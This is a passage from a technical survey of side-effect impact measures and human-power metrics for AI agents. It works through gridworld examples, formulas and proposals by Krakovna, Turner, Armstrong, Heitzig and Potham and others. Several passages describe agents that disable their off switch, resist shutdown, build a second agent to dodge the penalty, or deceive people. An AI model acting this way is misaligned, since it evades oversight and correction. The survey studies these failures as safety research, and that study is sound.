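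Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison for AUP in five gridworlds, using agents that planned nine steps ahead. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, AUP got the best outcome in all five. With the inaction baseline, it failed only in the world where the agent rescues a vase from a belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a human and disabled its own off switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, however, every starting-state penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch. They think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible.

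### When undoing is the right thing to do

These results made stepwise inaction the favoured baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons. But *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a fault that rollouts don't fix.

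Suppose an agent has to drive along a straight road to its destination, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving if the agent does nothing. When the agent accelerates, the rollout therefore predicts the collision, and the agent receives the full penalty for it whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, it hits the pedestrian by default, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the car never left, so the agent has a reason to brake.

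Braking and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, because each undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier action. The rescue was the purpose of the task, whereas the danger to the pedestrian was a by-product. Stepwise inaction removes the reason for both kinds of offsetting.

Krakovna therefore suggests going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the belt example, the designer could reward the robot for every step that the vase stays whole instead of once for the rescue. If the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step, the robot would then lose more by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. This seems reasonable to ask of a designer, because a task reward should at least describe what the agent is supposed to achieve, even if it can't list everything the agent should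 leave alone.

If such a reward isn't available, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline would be a world where the vase is already off the belt. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. It also still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

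The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start, so the penalty no longer depends only on the current state and action, as standard learning methods assume. One remedy is to draw a single baseline state at random from the no-op rollout that begins at the starting state. Another is to compute one penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of no-ops, but this requires a complete model of the environment.

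In the comments, Stuart Armstrong took the pedestrian example as evidence that an impact measure needs information about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo either effect, and that the measure, not the baseline, should account for the difference in size. Attainable utility and relative reachability would penalise the collision more because it removes more options. She later agreed that impact measures are unlikely to work without any information about meaning.

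### What counts as doing nothing

All of this assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean that nobody ever switches the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy of constant no-ops, and assume that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. For software agents, a contract can define the no-op. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts a payment, an email or a code deployment as a side effect if it changes designated outside systems compared with an agreed no-op and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change.

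In other settings, doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. With stepwise inaction, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. With rollouts, the agent is also penalized each time it steers to stay on the road, because steering avoids the default crash. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. The baseline could also be a weak policy or a human's choices. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

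*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines inaction as a symbolic action that leaves the state unchanged. This is the same as a no-op in a still room, but not when a vase is moving on a conveyor belt, because the vase would have to stop. Comparing with the unchanged present also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, as Turner pointed out under Krakovna's post. If the agent is on now and could avoid shutdown, letting someone switch it off is a huge loss of ability compared with the present, so the agent receives a penalty. If the baseline is a no-op that would also end in shutdown, accepting shutdown adds no penalty.

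### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The baseline also matters for the future-task method (Krakovna et al., 2020). In its basic form, the method rewards the agent according to how quickly it could complete a randomly drawn future task, such as reaching some goal state, from its current state.

This reward leads to interference. By the paper's definition, there is an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero and only the auxiliary reward remains. For example, a world might have two states, "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten". The sushi gets eaten by default and never comes back, but the agent can stop it from being eaten. If the two states are equally likely to be the future goal, γ = 0.9 and the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1, then from the second step on, preventing the meal earns 0.855 and allowing it earns 0.45.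 Allowing it would earn at least as much only if "sushi eaten" were at least ten times as likely to be the goal as "sushi on the belt".

The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task from their respective states, and the reward arrives only when both have finished:

$$\text{auxiliary reward}=\beta D\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}\right]$$

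Here $p_i$ is the probability of future task i, $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it, and $n'_i$ is the number the imagined agent needs. The weight β sets how much future tasks count, and D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. If the baseline policy has made a task impossible, $n'_i$ is infinite and the term is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gets no reward from it for saving the sushi.

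Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. This is because the larger of the two numbers of steps is at least the imagined agent's number, so each term is at most what the agent would get by following the baseline. In this setting, the reward also gives the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty with an inaction baseline.

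The proof doesn't carry over to worlds with chance. In the paper's example, a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. We assume that a future task requires the vase, and we ignore delays. If random events are independent in the two branches and the agent does nothing, the vase stays intact in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Keeping the human away from the vase raises this to 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. If the same random events occurred in both branches, the probability would be 0.9 whether or not the agent interfered. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare outcomes under the same random events, but say it's unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

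Recent work on learned models has made some progress on this. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model on synchronised simulations of different actions, so that their shared randomness cancels out. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, infers the circumstances behind an observed event and reuses them in every alternative it simulates. Both aim to choose better actions rather than measure side effects, but they produce the kind of comparison the future-task method needs.

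In experiments on a version of Sushi where interfering takes a longer path, the exact method interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. The exact method also avoided all side effects in three other worlds, including a puzzle where the agent collects two coins without pushing boxes into positions they can't leave. A reward for being able to return to the starting state prevented side effects in only one of these worlds, since the other two require irreversible actions. On a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1. In Sushi, adding the baseline cut the approximation's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

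### Penalising only the final result

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose distance-impact penalties, which use a measure of distance between states. They prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment. One way to get this property is to add to the penalty whenever the agent moves further from a reference state and subtract from it whenever the agent moves closer. Without discounting, the total is the final distance minus the initial distance, whatever path the agent takes. An agent that opens a door on its way out can therefore cancel the added penalty by closing the door. The penalties work with learning methods that have no model of the environment, and in gridworlds they prevented side effects while letting the agent finish its task.

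A penalty on the final result still needs a baseline to measure distance from. If the baseline is the starting state, a change that the agent didn't cause counts as impact, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, a robot that gets a one-time reward for rescuing a vase can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back in danger. With either baseline, the penalty also ignores temporary harm. An agent could lock someone in a room for a day without being penalized, as long as it lets them out and the day leaves no trace in the final state.

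### Disagreeing with one's later self

Another objection, which Armstrong raised in a comment on Krakovna's post, is that stepwise inaction makes the agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. Anyone who controls those restrictions could then extract reward from the agent and give it nothing useful in return.

In his example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for reaching a red button. The blue button is eight steps away. The red button is seven steps away at the start, but the direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one. The robot is penalised for each step towards the red button, because the button becomes easier to reach, and for each step away, because it becomes harder to reach.

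Suppose the route is a straight line running east, with the red button three squares south of its midpoint. The discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty weight is 1. The blue button is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430, but the penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 0.501, so the robot does better by staying where it is. Now suppose it can block itself from moving south for the next twelve turns, without using any time to do so. The red button is then fifteen turns away, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.272 for the loss of ability. Walking to the blue button adds no further penalty, because the robot would have to wait before going south anyway. The total is 0.430 − 0.272 = 0.158, so the robot blocks itself and sets off.

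The robot was never going to move south, so giving up that ability changes only what it *could* have done, which is what the penalty measures. A robot that can't move south poses little danger, but the example shows that an agent can lower its measured impact without changing what it does to the world.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the measure, not the baseline. The same trick works with both the starting-state and inaction baselines. Attainable utility depends on which actions are open to the agent, because it measures how well the agent could do with its best policy. If a penalty depended only on states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and an agent maximising it would have no reason to restrict itself. But this protection is limited, because one can describe the blocked robot as having the same actions in a new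 state where "move south" does nothing. The agent is then formally consistent but behaves just as before.

Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a related way to avoid the penalty. The agent builds a second agent to do the work and from then on takes only no-ops. In a deterministic world, the actual state then always matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero. A commenter points out that rollouts would penalise building the second agent, because they predict what it will do. Armstrong answered that this penalty may still be smaller than the penalty for doing the work directly, since a capable second agent can control its effects on the auxiliary rewards very precisely. The commenter concedes that the agent may gain from this on something like the winding road, where it would otherwise be penalised for every turn of the wheel.

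The table below compares the baselines on the three faults that depend on the choice of baseline. It omits time inconsistency because that fault can arise with any of these baselines when the measure is attainable utility.

| Baseline | Interference | Offsetting of the task's result | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Possible, if the task changes the starting state | Penalised when they happen, if the episode lasts that long |
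| Inaction | No, in deterministic worlds | Yes, unless the task reward pays for keeping the result | Penalised when they happen, if the episode lasts that long |
| Inaction, restarted at each task reward | No, in deterministic worlds | No, if rewards are rare and mark real achievements | Penalised, with rollouts at each restart and at the end |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Missed |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | Penalised in advance, with no reason to undo them |

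## Replacing the optimal policy with a weaker one

The baseline determines which two situations the measure compares. Their values are still those an agent would achieve by pursuing each auxiliary reward optimally from there. This does little harm in small worlds, where the best policy is easy to find and the robot can follow it. In larger worlds, the optimal value takes a lot of computation to find and depends on abilities that nobody has.

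Turner, posting as TurnTrout, gives the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone who sees it. Every optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue its goal, so the person's average optimal value is still high, even though by any ordinary standard they have almost no power. If someone disarmed the soldiers, the person's optimal value would hardly rise, so a measure based on it would show little impact.

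Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents, too, need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and they study decision rules that range from optimal to random.

A more practical problem is the computation needed to find a separate optimal policy for each auxiliary reward. In the SafeLife experiments of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the first 1.1 million of 5 million training steps went into building one auxiliary reward and learning its values, before the agent started to learn its task under the penalty. The paper calls the learned values a "stand-in" for the optimal ones. So even standard AUP departs from the optimal values in practice, in ways that depend on how training happens to turn out.

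### Two places for a policy

A policy enters the penalty in two places, which a more general formula keeps apart:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\left|Q_i^{\pi_i}(s,a)-Q_i^{\pi_i}(s,b(s))\right|$$

The measure compares action a with the action chosen by the baseline policy b. The evaluation policy πᵢ is the policy that someone is assumed to follow afterwards to pursue reward i. In standard AUP, b always chooses the no-op and πᵢ is the optimal policy for reward i. A designer can weaken either policy without changing the other.

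Turner has suggested training a "dumber" policy to use as b. On the winding road, such a policy could keep the car in its lane, so the measure would penalize spilling the coffee but not steering. The designer still has to know roughly what should normally happen. Changing b also doesn't solve the problem with the soldiers, because both Q-values still assume optimal behaviour afterwards. Solving it requires changing πᵢ or how the measure uses the optimal values.

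### Keeping the optimum and changing the comparison

Turner's proposal for very capable agents keeps the optimal policy. He expects a superintelligent agent's optimal value to stay close to its maximum even if someone confines the agent to a box, so an ordinary scaled penalty would register almost nothing. He also describes how an agent could cheat an auxiliary reward for staying switched on. The agent builds a machine that watches it and holds its prospects of survival at their old level whenever the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake. The agent can then gain any amount of power for its real task without changing its measured ability to survive.

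Turner makes four changes in turn. The table applies them to the robot from the first example, which is two steps from a door by the short route and four by the long one. Each penalty in the table is for the robot's first step and is given as a multiple of λ.

| Change | Short route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Use the task reward as the only auxiliary reward | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| Compare only the values of the next states | 0.123 | 0.111 |
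| Divide by the cost of waiting, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,∅) | 1.111 | 1 |
| Count only increases | 1.111 | 0 |

The first change stops the trick with the machine and means the agent needs only one value function. The second change leaves out the reward the agent collects during the step, so the agent can take any amount of immediate reward as long as its later prospects stay the same. This is safe only if taking reward one step at a time is safe.

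The third change has the largest effect. The robot's optimal value is 8.1 and waiting one step lowers it by 0.81, so dividing by the loss from waiting makes the penalty about nine times as large. The penalty no longer shrinks as the agent's prospects improve, but every useful step towards the door now incurs a penalty greater than λ. If waiting is already optimal, the loss is zero and the agent waits. The last change lets the agent take a deliberately slower route, or use up a one-off reward, without a penalty.

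In a gridworld with an off switch, a model-free agent disabled the switch under the original penalty whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the final version, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. This is encouraging, but the agent can still escape the penalty by the earlier trick of building a second agent. The first agent programs the second to hold it back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work at once if construction finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same value, so building adds no penalty.

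### Policies that don't adapt

Using one fixed policy for every reward takes the least computation. Nothing has to be maximised, and the values solve a set of linear equations, one per state, with the same matrix for every reward. But the values then measure how well each goal *will* fare, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's expected utility. By this measure, the steel behind the fence would have no impact on shipbuilding until someone built ships. Measuring what is attainable requires a policy that changes with the goal, even if it pursues each goal badly.

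A separate fixed policy for each goal meets this condition but can still miss a great deal. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival and is three steps away on foot, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.729. If someone leaves a bicycle that gets a rider there in one step, the value under the optimal policy rises to 0.9, an impact of +0.171. Under a policy of always walking, the value is 0.729 with or without the bicycle, so neither leaving it nor stealing it has any impact.

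Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use fixed policies to measure an agent's effect on others. The agent finishes its own task first, and then other people or machines act, following policies they have already acquired. The agent doesn't need to know who they are. It has a list of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each, and if it ends its task in state s′ it receives

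$$\alpha_1\,r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

where r₁ is its own reward for the last step. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to the others.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it for a whole shift, long after it stops needing it. Suppose, in a version of this example, that every step a worker takes has a reward of −1, returning the tool takes the agent three extra steps, and having it in the shed saves the next worker five. Without discounting, the agent returns the tool if α₂ is more than 0.6 times α₁. If the next worker has only a 50% chance of needing the tool, α₂ has to be more than 1.2 times α₁.

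Now suppose the agent leaves the tool on a bench that is closer to the next worker than the shed is. This helps an optimal worker but hurts one who always looks in the shed first. The fixed policy captures that loss, but not that the worker may soon learn to check the bench.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider a version that uses the value for the worst-off person instead of the average. Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for improvements. In all the versions, the agent receives the extra reward only at the end, so it might put off finishing if it expects a bad result. The paper proves that an optimal agent finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative task reward, and some policy is certain to reach a terminal state from any state.

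### A chooser that makes mistakes

A less rigid kind of weak policy notices every option but sometimes picks the wrong one. The usual choice is a Boltzmann policy, which takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. (Armstrong uses a weak maximiser for a different purpose, to compare the importance of agents.)

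With β = 1 and two options worth 1 and 0, a Boltzmann chooser takes the good one with probability e/(e + 1), so the situation is worth 0.731. Adding a second worthless option lowers the probability to e/(e + 2) and the value to 0.576. The optimal value is 1 in both cases because an optimal policy can always ignore an extra option. A Boltzmann chooser can't, and people can't fully ignore extra options either, for example when they read a long menu or work in a cluttered workshop.

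If the only noisy choice is whether to ride the bicycle or walk, the same chooser rides with probability 0.543. The goal is then worth 0.822, and the bicycle has an impact of +0.093, a little over half its impact under the optimal policy.

Boltzmann values have the awkward feature of depending on how one counts the options. If we add an exact copy of the *good* option to the original pair, the value rises from 0.731 to 0.845, although the chooser can't do anything new. Thorstad's Dreamland example causes a similar problem for POWER by splitting one uninteresting situation into many states.

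They also depend on the units of reward. If the two options are worth 2 and 0, the chooser takes the good one with probability 0.881, so doubling the rewards more than doubles the value. Dividing by the scale therefore no longer makes the AUP penalty independent of units, and the designer has to fix the units before choosing β.

### A person in place of the maximiser

A single number β can't describe which plans a person would think of. For the soldiers example, TurnTrout prefers to imagine a learning algorithm of roughly human ability that takes a history of observations and a goal, and returns a policy. A person's power is then how well those policies do on average over many goals. This algorithm would not discover the twitches, so the person facing the soldiers has little power.

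This also explains how someone can gain power by surprise. A listener asked how power could change, since a prisoner who can think of a way out already has everything outside. Turner agreed that this is a big problem for optimal value. But if escape is too hard for the prisoner, they gain power when someone else opens the door. Another listener asked how to tell which solutions a person can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history or stopping its search after a set time, but said he had no clean answer yet.

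A commenter on the talk considers using the agent itself as the evaluation policy. The penalty for an action would depend on how well the agent expects to do at many goals after taking it, if given those goals. A first step towards a button that grants omnipotence would get a large penalty, because an agent that takes the first step expects to take the rest. But if the same step also leads towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to hold it back later, in which case the first step would get little penalty.

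Turner's idea of non-obstruction leaves the person's abilities abstract. It uses a function, pol, that takes a goal P and returns the policy a person would follow in pursuit of it. The impact on goal P of switching on an AI is

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on})-V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off})$$

and the AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if this is never negative for any goal in the set.

In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can have donuts or dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI picks one of pancakes, donuts and dogs. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who would rather have donuts or dogs. Any other fixed choice also obstructs somebody, because the person's goal doesn't affect the outcome once the AI is on. An AI that doesn't know the person's goal can avoid obstructing it by leaving the choice to the person, whose policy depends on that goal.

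The result depends heavily on how capable pol is. An AI that turns everything into paperclips would ruin nearly every goal for ordinary people, but might hardly affect people far more intelligent than it. With a weak pol, the measure also counts manipulation as impact. If an AI's sales talk gets a shopper to buy blue shoes regardless of which shoes they wanted, the AI has obstructed most of their possible preferences. An optimal shopper would see through the sales talk, so under the optimal policy the manipulation would have no impact.

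However, a weak pol can make useful advice count as obstruction. Suppose an AI has information that would make people with goal P far more effective, but would lead people with goal Q to make small concessions to P. If both goals are in the set, a non-obstructive AI has to withhold the information, even if someone unsure which goal is theirs would gladly accept a small loss under Q for a large gain under P.

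In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction and a stronger condition, shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Turner offers pol only as a tool for thinking, because nobody can write down what a person would do for every goal.

### Human power in bits

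Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace pol with an explicit model. Their robot has no task of its own. It tries to increase the power of the people around it without knowing or guessing what they currently want.

A goal in this model is a set of states that a person might like to reach. The person gets 1 for reaching the set and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, the value of a goal is the probability of reaching it. The robot first predicts how a person with a given goal would act. The person follows habit with some probability and a Boltzmann policy otherwise. The person estimates the Q-values in that policy from their beliefs about other people's behaviour, including social norms, and assumes that the robot will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption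 because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, and they don't defend it as realistic.

The robot then calculates how often such a person would in fact reach the goal, given what the robot really plans to do and what other people with randomly drawn goals would do. This is the person's effective goal-reaching ability, written Vᵉ(s,g) for goal g in state s. The person's power adds up these abilities over all the possible goals:

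$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V^{e}(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The result is in bits because the logarithm is base 2. A person who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, the same as three independent yes-or-no choices. If the person can also reach any one of four outcomes with certainty in an unrelated matter, they have 8 × 4 = 32 combinations and 3 + 2 = 5 bits of power.

The exponent ζ is larger than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can reach any one of the four with probability ½, and so has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

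In the 2025 paper these choices are partly a matter of convenience. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same formula from axioms. The axioms require that goals count equally whatever their labels, that any increase in ability raises power, that goals equally achievable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and that unreachable goals add nothing. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum over goals. The ranking must also stay the same when every goal is delayed by the same factor. Together with the preference for reliability, this means that each term in the sum is the ability to achieve a goal, raised to an exponent ζ above 1. Requiring power to add up across unrelated matters then gives the logarithm.

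The axioms don't fully determine how to measure ability for a single goal, so the paper uses the simplest available form, a discounted probability of reaching the goal. It also allows any model of how people behave given their goals, such as the 2025 model.

The preference for reliability is harder to accept in an impact measure than in a general measure of power. With ζ = 2, a person with a 0.5 chance of reaching each of two goals has −1 bit of power. If an action changes the chances to 0.9 and 0.1, power rises to −0.29 bits. The measure counts this as an improvement even if the person's actual goal is the second one, which they are now unlikely to reach. AUP would count the loss for the second goal separately.

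### How this differs from empowerment

Empowerment is also measured in bits. For a single choice, it is the most information the choice can carry about the outcome. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as large as empowerment if the person is perfectly rational, every outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1. For example, suppose the person chooses between two switches, each of which brings about its own outcome with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1. Power is then log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

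The inequality can fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose both switches work perfectly, but the person operating them is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it depends only on what the switches do, but power is log₂(0.731 + 0.731), or about 0.55 bits.

The next table extends this example to menus of different lengths, where each option leads to a different goal.

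| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.79 | −0.01 |

With ζ = 2, this person has the most power with two options. In general the best number of options is about

$$k^*\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. A robot that maximised empowerment would make the menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham attribute the difference to human mistakes, but the formula shows that it also depends on ζ. With ζ = 1 there is no best length, since each new option adds more to the total than it takes away from the others. The limit on menu length is therefore partly a value judgement about reliability.

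### What a robot would do with it

To guide a robot, the measure has to combine the power of several people over time. The 2026 paper gives the power of everyone at one moment as

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ sets how much priority the least powerful get. With ξ = 1, if two people each have 1 bit and one of them loses it, no gain by the other can make up for the loss. The paper then combines the moments with discounting and prefers a steady level of power to an uneven one. The robot chooses actions with a Boltzmann policy of its own, partly in case the measure leaves out something important that full maximisation would destroy.

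Neither paper uses human power as a penalty on some other task. The 2026 paper mentions that human power could serve as a constraint, for example by ruling out actions that lower long-term human power. This would make it an impact measure in the usual sense.

Both papers work out what a robot would do in simple situations. In one, a person orders the robot to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's ability to get the intended result is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once, though the 2025 paper had it asking twice because its formula didn't discount the first round of questions. An optimal person would never give the wrong order, so under the optimal policy asking for confirmation would only waste time.

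Commitments are another example. If the robot leaves two buttons unlabelled, the person can only guess which leads to A and which to B. With ζ = 2, the person then has −1 bit of power, less than if the robot just did A. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit, but the chooser with β = 1 gains only 0.1 bits compared with the robot just doing A.

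The robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because losing its help forever would reduce their power. If it considers its help important enough, it may disable the pause button as well. It may also give people false beliefs about each other if that leads them to cooperate. Disabling the buttons and creating false beliefs both increase human power as the robot measures it, so a robot that overestimates its own usefulness has a reason to resist the people who could correct it.

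The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. A simulated human in a gridworld has a goal behind a locked door that it can't open. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. It learns a model of how the human would head for each square, then learns which of its own actions increase the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

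This shows that a robot can learn useful behaviour from the measure alone, at least in a world with one human and a few rooms. It is weak evidence for using the weaker policy, because opening the door also increases the human's ability under the optimal policy. A better test would use a case where the two policies lead to different recommendations, such as a menu that is too long or an order that might be a mistake. The 2026 paper adds no experiments and leaves empirical work to a companion paper.

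### What the change gains and loses

With a weaker policy, the measure can capture changes in people as well as in their surroundings. A riding lesson adds no value under the optimal policy, because under that policy the person could already ride. For the person who always walks, the lesson raises the value of the goal from 0.729 to 0.9 once the bicycle is there.

How much computation a weaker policy saves depends on the kind of policy. A fixed policy takes little computation to evaluate, but a behavioural model has to be learned, and the robot must then compute an ability for every person and every goal. The 2026 paper describes a shortcut for worlds where no two paths lead to the same state. In such a world, if every state is a possible goal and people plan one step at a time, their power can be computed with a single recursion instead of a separate calculation for each goal. In worlds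 with loops, the equations for a Boltzmann policy can have more than one solution, so the measure may not be well defined.

With a weaker policy, the designer loses the guarantee that more options never reduce value. An AI that removed the second worthless option from the earlier example would raise the chooser's value from 0.576 to 0.731. This might help the person, as clearing a cluttered bench would. But the AI relies on a model of the person to decide which options are worthless, and if that model underestimates what the person can do, the AI will remove options they could have used. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in inaccurate world models, particularly in the part that models human behaviour.

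The measure also omits abilities that people have but don't yet use. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because the unreadable ones add nothing to human power and handing them over takes time. It ends up controlling more of the world than the people it serves do. If the measure used the optimal policy, the unreadable switches would count as a human ability, because some policy presses the right ones, whether or not anyone can find it.

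The optimal policy overrates what people can do, so a measure based on it can miss a loss of power when some way around the loss remains, even one too clever for people to find. A weak policy can underrate both people and machines. If a designer uses one to measure how much power an AI is gaining, anything the AI could exploit but the weak policy could not will have no measured impact. Whether to weaken the policy therefore depends partly on whether the designer is measuring the abilities of people or of a machine.

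## Checking that the measure is well defined

An impact is the difference between two values, so it is well defined only if both values exist and are unique. Most of this is automatic in a small gridworld with discounting and an optimal policy, but it must be checked when a designer drops the discounting, allows infinitely many actions, adds other agents or uses a weaker policy. The order of the checks matters because, for example, choosing a scale is pointless until the values are known to be finite.

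### Finite values

The robot is two steps from the door by the short route and four by the detour, and it collects 1 at every step once it is at the door. Without discounting, both routes have infinite value, so the impact of blocking the short route would be ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

Discounting solves this as long as the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds M in size, no value exceeds M/(1 − γ), which is 10 for M = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the rewards are unbounded, the discounted total can be infinite. For example, if the reward doubles at every step and γ = 0.9, each step adds 1.8 times as much as the one before. This can't happen in a world with finitely many states and actions, because there is always a largest reward. Armstrong and Levinstein also bound the utility of the AI's task, but they do so to keep the AI from justifying a large penalty by an even larger gain. They don't bound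 the penalty.

The other solution is a finite horizon. In an episode of 20 steps, the short route earns 18 and the way round earns 16, so blocking the short route has an impact of −2. But values now depend on the time left, so the designer has to include it in the state. With three steps to go, for example, the short route earns 1 and the way round earns nothing. In the gridworlds of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, episodes end after at most 20 steps but the agent doesn't observe the step number, so it has to learn a single value for early and late visits to the same square.

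The designer must also choose what value to assign to the end of the episode. In those gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, and every auxiliary value then drops to zero. Finishing the task therefore has a scaled penalty of exactly 1. The agent earns 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes when λ is above 1. This effect comes from the convention of setting the values to zero, since a real room still exists after a robot completes its task. A designer can avoid the effect by letting the auxiliary values continue past the end of the episode.

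AUP itself passes this check when there are finitely many states and future rewards are discounted. The thesis proves that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, converges with probability 1 for both the penalised reward and the values of the agent that maximises it, even though the agent is still learning the penalty.

### Average reward and ergodicity

Some systems, such as energy networks, run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor. For these, one can use the average reward per step, as Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do. They define the average reward J and a relative value Q, which adds up how far the rewards lie above or below that average:

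$$J(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\qquad Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}-J(\pi)\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right]$$

For the door reward, J is 1 by either route, so the average alone shows no impact. The relative value is −2 by the short route, where the robot misses two rewards, and −4 by the longer route, where it misses four. Blocking the short route therefore has an impact of −2, as before.

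To make sure that these quantities exist, Pieroth and colleagues assume that every policy gives every action a positive probability and that the resulting sequence of states is *ergodic*. This means that the system can get from any state to any other (irreducibility) and that its returns to a state are not tied to a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). The system then has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state, and J is the same from every starting state.

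To see why irreducibility matters, suppose a robot tosses a coin and enters one of two rooms that it can never leave. The left room gives a reward of 1 per step and the right room gives 0. The expected average reward is ½ from the start but 1 from inside the left room. Measured against ½, the relative value of the left room grows by ½ at every step without limit.

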